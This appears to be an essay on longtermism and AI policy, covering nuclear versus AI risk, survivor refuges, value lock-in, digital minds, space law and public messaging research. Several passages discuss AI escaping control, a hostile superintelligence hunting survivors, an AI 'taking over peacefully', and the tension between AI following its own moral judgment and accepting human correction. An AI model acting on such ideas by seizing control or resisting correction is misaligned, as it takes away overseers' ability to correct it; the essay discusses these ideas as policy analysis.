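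The rise from 23% to 50% is good evidence that many people hadn't considered the far future when they first answered. It is weaker evidence that half of the public would be longtermists on reflection, because reminding people to think about something also suggests to them that it matters. The 77% figure depends on telling respondents that the survivors' descendants would have no wars, crime or depression, which nobody can promise. In a small sample of people who had already made existential risk their main cause, 24 out of 28 judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

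### Nuclear war and AI

Nuclear war matters less to longtermists, relative to AI, because it would probably leave survivors. Ord gives a full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance and an AI catastrophe a 10% chance. If the war would kill five billion people and the AI catastrophe eight billion, the expected deaths are 250 million and 800 million, which makes AI about three times as important for people alive today. But Ord estimates the existential risk at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI, which makes AI 100 times as important by that measure.

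By the first standard, therefore, a project that removes a hundredth of the nuclear risk matches one that removes a hundredth of the AI risk if it costs less than a third as much. By the second standard, it has to cost a hundredth as much, and few nuclear projects are likely to be that cheap.

The second ratio is probably too high. Shulman and Thornley note that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes and harm the societies that go on to shape the future. If one such war in ten eventually led to an existential catastrophe, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 0.5%, and AI would be 20 times as important as nuclear war. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill adds that a catastrophe that killed billions might destroy today's democracies. He thinks the world is more democratic than we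 should expect if history were rerun, and that survivors would probably be less trusting and less open to new moral ideas.

### Refuges for survivors

A pure longtermist good does little for people alive now but improves humanity's long-term prospects. The main example in Shulman and Thornley's chapter is a refuge, a large and well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation.

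Suppose that a refuge for 1,000 people costs $1 billion, and that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside it. The refuge would save ten living people in expectation, at $100 million each, which is about seven times what the US Department of Transportation would pay to prevent a death. If the survivors had a 10% chance of rebuilding civilisation, the refuge would also give humanity a 0.1% chance of a future it would otherwise lose. If that future held 100 trillion people, the refuge would save 100 billion future lives in expectation, at one cent each. At this price, the refuge would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only if the test counted future people.

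Refuges would help more after a nuclear war or a pandemic than after an AI takeover, because a hostile superintelligence could search for the survivors. They are thus a better example of longtermist policy in general than of longtermist AI policy.

To justify building refuges without overriding citizens' wishes, Shulman and Thornley propose that cost-benefit analysis include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein had already argued for this, reasoning that people are worse off when a policy violates something they care about morally. American law has precedents. The Justice Department has considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. A court also rejected one of the Interior Department's measures of environmental damage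 because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

If 330 million Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley think this would pay for extensive refuges, and that spending much more would reduce the risk only a little further. They don't think charities could raise the money, because many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too. They also argue that a technical objection to counting altruism doesn't apply here. The objection is that if a government counts my concern for the benefits you receive, it should also count my concern for the taxes you pay, and the two may cancel out. But people born centuries from now won't pay for a refuge built today, so there is no cost to them to subtract.

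The $5 is an illustration, and survey evidence about the real figure is mixed. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans what share of world income should go towards reducing extinction risk. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought the world was already spending. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Both questions concerned disasters that might kill the respondents. A better test of support for refuges would be to ask people what they would pay for one that had no room for them.

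Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists may try to persuade people to value the far future more, but shouldn't lobby governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. One reason is respect for other people's preferences. Another is that people may refuse to work with longtermists if they fear longtermists would sacrifice the present generation once in power. Under this proposal, a government can fund refuges without treating future people as equals, but only because some living voters already care about future people.

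### Futures that humanity survives

Humanity could avoid extinction and still have a poor future. In a 2022 comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill worried that people who focus on existential risk would overlook one such outcome, in which AI does what its owners want and its owners use it to lock in bad values. He thought a large share of the future's expected value was at stake.

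In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) turns this worry into an argument about priorities. He multiplies the chance that humanity avoids extinction and permanent loss of control by the value of the future if it does, measured as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach. In the first essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he supposes that the chance of survival is 80% and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2% of that value (20% × 10%), while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72% (80% × 90%). Just raising the value of a surviving civilisation's future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

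The first three rows below use MacAskill's figures, and the last uses a more cheerful assumption about quality:

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

The future's quality has more room for improvement than humanity's chance of survival only if humanity is closer to certain survival than to the best possible future. Most people would probably be delighted with a peaceful, prosperous world without poverty or disease, and might rate it 90% as good as the best possible future. MacAskill thinks such a "common-sense utopia" could be far worse than the best futures.

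One of his reasons is that several things may all have to go right. If the value of the future were the product of humanity's scores on ten problems, such as the treatment of animals, the distribution of power and the use of space, a civilisation that scored 80% on every one would achieve only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the best possible value. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. (Fin Moorhouse publishes as "finm".) A crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large or their navigation is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the island is small and that most people in the future won't be steering towards it.

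Multiplication gives a lower score than addition. If the ten problems contributed separately, the same civilisation would score 80%. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining a low-scoring future as barren, since our own world, even without its harm and pain, might be worth only about one hundred-thousandth as much as the best future.

The largest weakness is that the table compares whole problems, while a donor needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve. MacAskill admits that improving the quality of the future may be harder than preventing extinction, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. He also expects other people to neglect the quality of the long-term future, because their interests and moral views give them much more reason to prevent a disaster that could kill their families.

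### Dictatorship and value lock-in

In the past, dictators died, their successors disagreed with them, and rivals or new technologies upset their plans. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, describes how advanced AI could remove these limits. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a particular constitution and give it control of the army and police. It could store copies of the AI in several places and use the original to check whether later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design their successors, whether AI systems or children, to share their values. A government wouldn't need all these powers at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40.

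Living people would suffer under such a regime too, and some measures against it don't need a longtermist justification because they would protect people within a few years. Examples from MacAskill's proposals for Forethought include requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and testing models for secret loyalty to one leader.

But people alive today would experience at most the first century of a regime that lasted a million years, or one ten-thousandth of it. If superintelligence gave them the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, they would have a selfish reason to care about the next millennium. Their rulers would also have a stronger reason to hold on to power, since they could expect to enjoy it for much longer.

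People alive today would have even less reason to object to a popular form of lock-in. If every country agreed to a permanent constitution that kept everyone now living safe and prosperous but contained an unnoticed moral mistake, only later generations would be harmed by it. MacAskill's solution is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, so terms that protect future people in this way can also suit present governments.

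A longtermist may also want something different from AI itself. People who care only about the next few decades may be satisfied with AI that obeys its operators and doesn't harm anyone. MacAskill also wants it to have good values of its own, so that it gives rulers better advice and does less damage if it ever escapes control. Such an AI might take over peacefully and leave people in charge of the Earth. But he acknowledges that training AI to follow its own moral judgment could conflict with making it accept human correction. Someone who counted only living people would probably give up the better values if instilling them raised the risk of a takeover even slightly.

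### Digital minds

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could multiply faster than people and live where people can't. If digital beings can be happy or suffer, their treatment could matter more than everything that happens to humans. It is hard to decide what rights they should have. The extremes range from people owning digital minds as they now own software to digital minds having every human right, including the vote, and soon outvoting humans.

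He fears that early decisions will persist because people will get used to owning AI and profiting from its work. He also expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights. He calls for more research and public discussion, and suggests that companies hire staff to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has done, and that governments include at least vague principles about it in their policies.

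Living people have reasons both to support and to oppose protections for AI systems. Cheap AI labour could make them richer, and Forethought warns that giving AI too many rights too soon could increase the risk of losing control, but a well-treated AI might have less reason to seize power. None of these reasons concerns what the AI experiences. Someone who counts every existing being would have to include any AI system that can already suffer, but could still ignore the far larger number not yet built. A law to protect those future systems would be a longtermist policy even if it passed next year.

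### Rules for space

The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of that energy could outgrow all its rivals without fighting a war, so anyone who expects rapid AI progress has a reason to want rules for the solar system. The benefits to living people of rules for other stars are much less obvious. MacAskill thinks those rules may matter most in the long run, because nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use are outside the solar system. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first might keep them indefinitely.

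The 1967 Outer Space Treaty names the Moon but groups the rest together as "other celestial bodies". MacAskill suggests that new space laws should require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system to claim resources. Few people are likely to oppose a clause about something they don't expect for centuries. MacAskill thinks such travel could begin within decades, and that by then the countries closest to achieving it would have much more to lose by agreeing to the restriction.

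Unlike a refuge, this clause would cost living people almost nothing. If it failed a cost-benefit test that counted only them, it would fail because it didn't benefit them. Many policies for the far future may be like this, which would make them much easier for a democracy to accept than the underground colonies that Shulman and Thornley warn about.

### Very large future suffering

Some longtermists care more about preventing suffering than about how many happy people will exist. They worry about "s-risks", futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. A dictator might torture simulated copies of enemies for entertainment, or the owner of a distant star system might create beings that live in constant pain. Forethought considers such risks a possible top priority, depending on a person's values and how much anyone can do about them, though MacAskill's essays focus on making good futures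 better.

People who see nothing bad about extinction beyond the deaths it causes can still care about suffering in the far future. Many think that we have no duty to create a happy child but that it would be wrong to create one who would only suffer. If they apply the same principle to people who might live in the year 10,000, they have a longtermist reason to prevent suffering but not to prevent extinction.

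Longtermists may even have to ask whether a long future is desirable. Parfit argued that more uncompensated suffering always makes an outcome worse, however much there is already. If extra happiness adds value only up to a limit, a large enough population could be worse than none at all, even if only one person in ten billion suffers. He called this the Absurd Conclusion and thought we should reject any view that leads to it. A longtermist who accepted it might spend money on preventing cruelty rather than extinction.

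Living people have some stake in preventing s-risks, because they might be among the victims. But they would be at most a tiny fraction of those who could suffer, so protecting them can provide very little of the justification for research on s-risks.

### Whether anyone can influence the far future

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has examined the worry that the effects of our actions fade. In his model, an unrelated event may at any time wipe out the difference an action has made. If the chance of this is 2% a year, the difference lasts 50 years on average, and a longtermist has little more reason to act than someone who cares only about their grandchildren. If the chance is one in a million a year, the difference lasts a million years on average. Tarsney found that longtermism could withstand this objection, but that the case for it may depend on small probabilities of enormous benefits.

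A related problem is Thorstad's result that preventing one catastrophe achieves much less if others remain likely. Mogensen raises a different problem, that we may have no idea whether an action's lasting effects will be good or bad. Saving a child's life changes who is born for centuries afterwards, and nobody can work out whether those changes will be an improvement on balance.

Greaves and MacAskill answer Tarsney's worry by arguing that extinction and lasting control by an AI or a dictator are exceptions. Forethought gives reasons to expect such control to last. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but then settles in one slot. If AI lets rulers prevent rebellions, accidents and changes of mind, past upheaval is a poor guide to how long their values will last. Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power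 that controlled the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That may rule out permanent lock-in, but a billion years is as long as the future Parfit had in mind.

MacAskill thinks extinction is a less clear exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve and build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. The chance that human extinction would leave it empty is then only about a quarter. An AI takeover might not leave it empty either, so a longtermist who wants humans to survive for the sake of the far future has to believe that humans would do better than whatever replaced them.

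That requires a judgment about quality, which sceptics say nobody can make. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to prefer a human civilisation to an AI one can't consistently refuse to compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. This doesn't seem to follow, because humans of any country share a great deal that an AI might lack, such as the capacity to feel pain or love a child. A person could therefore be fairly confident about the first comparison while having no idea about the second.

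The reply about lock-in therefore answers Tarsney's worry better than Mogensen's. An AI-enforced constitution might last a million years, but that doesn't help anyone predict whether a particular campaign today would make it better or worse. Some of MacAskill's proposals could backfire. For example, he suggests speeding up AI development in democracies to keep dictatorships from dominating the world, but this could make the race between democracies and dictatorships more dangerous. He expects many of his ideas to prove misguided or even harmful.

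Policies that keep options open need less foresight. A space treaty that expires after 20 years is a good idea if people in 2046 are likely to know more about the subject than people do now, whatever they decide. But if countries failed to renew the treaty, a race to claim resources might begin the day it lapsed, and the winners might keep what they took.

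## What motivates people to work on AI safety and the public to support it

Two people can vote for the same law on testing AI models, one to protect her children and the other to protect people living over the next million years. Their reasons don't change how well the law works, but they do affect how much each would give up for it, whether they would still support it if the danger seemed to recede, and what they would campaign for next.

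Fear for your own life is a good reason to support AI safety but a poor reason to make a career of it. Suppose a researcher's career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and she expects to live another 40 years. Her work adds at most 21 minutes to her own life expectancy, but in expectation it could save 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people have a self-interested reason to want a safer world but few have one to work for it, because those who do the work make much of the sacrifice and get little of the benefit. Lifland thought that people who cared only about themselves and their families would probably do better to enjoy the time they had. So unless she does it for the salary or the interesting problems, an AI safety researcher needs to care about strangers, though those strangers could all be alive today.

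### People who work in the field

Claire Zabel led a team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that tried to bring people into work on existential risk. In a 2022 memo, she argued that recruiters should talk more about the danger itself and less about effective altruism and longtermism. The strongest counterargument she could think of was that relatively few of the people she knew working full-time on AI or pandemics had come to the work through talk of existential risk alone, while a surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. When she published the memo in 2023, she noted that this seemed less true than it had the year before.

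Zabel's observation is weaker evidence for longtermism than it looks, because recruiters had mostly used effective altruism and longtermism to attract people, so few had heard a different pitch they could respond to. She had come to the field through effective altruism, but no longer thought her priorities depended on it or on longtermism.

Surveys of the field have mostly asked which causes people favour, not why. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 250 people active in effective altruism and 124 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 30% of the effective altruists approved of their movement's shift towards longtermist causes and about 35% disapproved. Only about a quarter thought those causes should be the movement's main focus. The respondents had expected their peers to be much keener on longtermist causes.

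David Moss of Rethink Priorities, which runs a larger survey of effective altruists, disputed this picture in the comments. In his data, AI and pandemics were the top priorities among more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, and people more involved in the movement supported these causes more. When he asked whether effects on the very long-term future were the most important consideration in doing good, one group tended to agree and another tended to disagree. But Moss warned that support for "longtermist" causes may have little to do with longtermism and may depend instead on, for example, what kinds of evidence people trust. Someone could also prioritise AI because they expect it to kill people they know, such as their friends.

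In AE Studio's sample, alignment researchers scored higher than effective altruists on valuing liberty and lower on compassion. This suggests that the field already includes many people who weren't drawn to it by the usual philosophical arguments, though the survey doesn't show why they joined.

Zabel thought that a pitch based on the danger itself was more likely to succeed in 2022 than ten years earlier. AI had become visibly more capable, more credible people had warned about it, and Covid-19 had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a disaster. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes to have gained support among effective altruists since 2022. Support for work on nuclear security and other existential risks has fallen since 2020. News about AI seems a better explanation for this pattern than longtermism, which might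 be expected to raise support for the other risks too. But a longtermist who decided that AI was most of the danger would also have changed her priorities. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold in two years, and a field expanding that quickly probably has to hire people who have never thought much about the far future.

### Testing messages on the public

Alexander thought the warning that "you and everyone you know" might die was a better pitch than anything about distant descendants. MacAskill wasn't convinced and, in his comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, cited tests by Rethink Priorities in which three messages did best. One used Covid-19 to argue for preparing for threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned of uncomfortably high odds that "your children or grandchildren will face" one of various unspecified threats. The third called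 for a good future for our children's children and their children's children.

MacAskill concluded that the educated public likes longtermism and existential risk about equally. A reader replied that the first two messages were mainly about risk, and that he couldn't find the study on Rethink's website. MacAskill had given no sample size or scores, so his readers couldn't tell how far ahead the three messages were. The messages are also poor evidence of support for longtermism. The line about children and grandchildren appeals to ordinary family concern, and even the third message extends only about four generations ahead. None of them mentions AI, which came last when Rethink asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks.

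Rethink Priorities gave more detail about its later tests in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In one of them, about 2,100 American adults saw either the names of several ideas, descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism was the least popular idea in all three groups. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Idea | Average rating |
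|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

Rethink estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism's average rating of 4.75 was still above the midpoint, so the average respondent mildly liked it. The description may also have put people off, since the American version referred to influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Rethink called these pilot studies and warned against relying on them too much. They do support MacAskill's remark that it is hard to predict which messages will work without testing them, since four of the six prediction markets Rethink set up on the results favoured the wrong answer.

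People may like an idea without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what would make people act by showing 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asking which would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth out of six themes, while most other groups ranked it last or second to last.

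The children in these messages face different dangers from the children in the line MacAskill quoted. In focus groups, participants kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. A parent who joins a campaign for that reason will want safer chatbots, and may have no opinion about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about such harms will create demand for laws that also reduce larger risks, but their test doesn't show that it would. They work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners. Their method only ranks messages against one another, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade someone who heard nothing else.

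A much smaller study suggests that such a message can persuade people who choose to listen to it. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and responded to questions and counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 attendees before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience was already worried, and the study doesn't show whether the changes in opinion lasted or led to action. It also didn't include a comparison audience that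 heard a longtermist talk.

### Agreement and priority

Public concern about AI varies with the question and the group polled. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When researchers at Harvard asked 273 undergraduates the same question in 2024, only about 40% agreed. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, and similar shares worried about its effects on relationships and jobs. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the world's problems. A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans feared AI would permanently put too many people out of work.

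AI researchers show the same pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But when a University College London survey asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risks, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The answers are compatible, because someone can take a danger seriously while worrying more about something else.

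For most policies, it may be enough that the public agrees with them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier polls and finds that majorities favour regulating AI. Voters who rank the issue low won't punish a government for acting on it or for ignoring it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that officials and lobbyists then decide what happens. In that case, the motives of a few thousand committed people could matter more than those of the public.

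### MacAskill's case for promoting goals

MacAskill thinks people should promote their goals rather than particular ways of achieving them, because the best way can change. He gives the example of telling people to eat less meat for their health. If the real aim is to reduce animal suffering, the advice may backfire, because people might replace beef with chicken, and it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Similarly, environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

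In 2022, MacAskill predicted what would happen if longtermists recruited people by telling them that AI may soon kill them. He thought these recruits would lose interest if AI progress slowed, might want AI sooner if they came to expect it to go well, and would overlook dangers such as value lock-in.

People drawn to AI safety by shorter-term concerns might also stop working on it too early. Another commenter pointed out that longtermists want to reduce existential risk permanently, whereas someone worried about her own lifetime only needs the risk to stay low until she dies. The two might work together for decades before they disagreed.

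Nobody has been able to test directly whether people would drift away from AI safety if AI progress slowed, because it has not slowed. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected. The closest comparison may be with Covid-19, which gave everyone a personal reason to fear pandemics. Yet Shulman and Thornley report that American spending on preventing the next pandemic barely increased, and that Congress dropped $2.7 billion for it from a major bill in 2022. Fear of a recent disaster evidently doesn't keep a government interested for long, though people who have changed careers may stay committed longer than politicians.

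There is also some evidence that people who join a movement for a general principle will follow it to new causes. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, effective altruists tended to say that the movement's abstract ideas had mattered more to them than its particular causes. About 57% thought they would probably have joined even if the movement had done little for the causes they then cared about most, while 32% thought they probably wouldn't have. Global health was clearly the movement's most favoured cause in 2015, and AI has gained on it since. But these surveys reach only people who stayed, and some of the change must come from new members replacing old ones. The abstract ideas were also those of effective altruism, which doesn't require longtermism.

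People can believe AI is dangerous without wanting to slow it down. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies have kept building more powerful systems. This doesn't show that a different pitch would have changed their minds. Elon Musk endorsed MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism and founded an AI company the following year. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most of the field had not come to want faster AI, which MacAskill had feared would happen. Bostrom's calculations for existing people show how someone could end up wanting faster AI by careful reasoning if they ignored everyone not yet born.

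The prediction that people would overlook lock-in has held up best. California's and New York's laws cover accidents, attacks and loss of control, but exclude the federal government's lawful activity. None of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested was about permanent dictatorship. Much of the detailed work on preventing lock-in comes from Forethought, where MacAskill and other longtermists work. Zabel accepted a version of his point. She thought the welfare of digital minds might one day matter more than preventing AI from escaping control, and that recruits who cared only about existential risk would then be less useful. Still, lock-in is harder to imagine than a cyberattack, and legislators might have neglected it however longtermists had described their aims.

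### The case against leading with longtermism

Nanda replied to MacAskill that people must accept the arguments that AI is dangerous before they can usefully work on AI risk. He thought that once they did, also persuading them of longtermism hardly mattered. He doubted that many people accepted the danger but chose to work on something else because they didn't care about future generations. He also worried that people who would gladly help make AI safe might stay away if the subject was introduced with a calculation about 10³⁰ future people. Elsewhere he called the emphasis on longtermism "unnecessarily exclusionary".

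Longtermism attracts unusual people. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) describe a general tendency to give less weight to the needs and rights of future generations, and say that people who embrace longtermism depart sharply from it. A field that recruited only longtermists would have a small pool to choose from. Nanda acknowledged that his argument applies more to finding people to work on AI than to changing society's values over a long period. He also doubted that slow changes in values would matter much if transformative AI arrived within 20 years.

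In 2022, one commenter who often spoke to newcomers said the newcomers took longtermism more seriously than the idea that AI might kill them personally. Another commenter, a psychology professor, thought constant talk of extinction led to burnout and fatalism, and that people working to prevent it needed a hopeful picture of the future to keep going. Offering that picture doesn't require claiming that the far future matters more than everything else.

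Longtermists' motivation also depends less on the exact size of the risk. A person who joined the field because she believed the risk was 20% might leave if she came to think it was 0.1%. A longtermist would still consider a 0.1% risk one of the most important problems in the world. This helps keep people in the field, but it can also make their conviction look immune to evidence.

### Present injustice and the fear of distraction

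Other critics think longtermism is a harmful motive even when it leads to good work. David Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* (2022), argues that a focus on existential risk gives people an excuse to ignore everything else, because poverty, racism and probably climate change won't end humanity and so hardly count on a long enough view. He quotes another critic, Émile Torres, who called longtermism "the world's most dangerous secular credo". Karpf also says longtermism flatters billionaires by making their businesses seem important to all of history.

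One of Karpf's examples is Danny Hillis, a computing pioneer who also co-founded a cancer research company. Hillis said that building a clock to run for 10,000 years was more important than the cancer work because it would make more difference to more people over the long run. Karpf, who has lost friends and relatives to cancer, would like a cure soon. Hillis belonged to a different group from MacAskill, but Karpf thinks the two have the same flaw.

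This is a strong objection to neglecting sick people for the sake of a monument, but a weaker one to AI safety, which could save those same people. Karpf agrees that we should guard against existential risks. In 2022 he thought that artificial general intelligence was nowhere close and might never exist, so the effort spent on it looked like a waste. Progress since then has made that view much harder to believe. His complaint therefore gives people like Nanda another reason to argue from the danger to living people. A longtermist could answer part of the complaint by supporting policies that also help the living, though she would still care far more about extinction than about a disaster that spared a few people.

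Many critics make a related complaint about any talk of extinction, longtermist or not. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that rich countries' fears get priority over harms already occurring in poorer countries, such as disinformation in Kenya.

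Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether frightening news has this effect on readers. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five headlines about existential risk and showed a control group nothing. The table gives the difference the headlines made to average ratings:

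| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
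| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Only one result suggested that the headlines distracted people from these immediate harms, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

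This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once. But Karpf's complaint is mostly about billionaires, foundations and governments, which have to divide limited money and time. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage.

### Honesty about reasons

Lifland objected to the near-term pitch for a different reason. He thought it would be somewhat dishonest for someone who cares about AI risk largely because of future generations to recruit others by saying that the danger to living people is reason enough, especially since some recruits might choose to work on global health if only living people counted. He was less sure that donors needed to hear a recruiter's real reasons, and even less sure that policymakers did.

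By the same standard, Nanda should not lead with longtermism, because he doesn't rely on it. Honesty therefore requires people with different reasons to say different things. Similarly, Alexander thought philosophers who were moved by longtermism should say so. Zabel worried about the older approach of introducing people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on existential risk, which seemed "a bit dicey" to her.

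A politician may care less about a longtermist's reasons than about what the longtermist will ask for next. To address this, Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists publicly commit to policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, including whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. They also say longtermists should not count trillions of future lives when calculating the cost of saving a life, and then compare the result with the limit governments use for living citizens. A refuge that saves living people at $100 million each could seem to cost one cent a life if future lives were counted, and an official who saw only the second figure might feel cheated when she learned how it was calculated.

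Neither rule prevents a longtermist from being open about her beliefs. She can tell the official that she cares most about people who will live thousands of years from now, and still defend a testing programme only on its value to the people who will pay for it.
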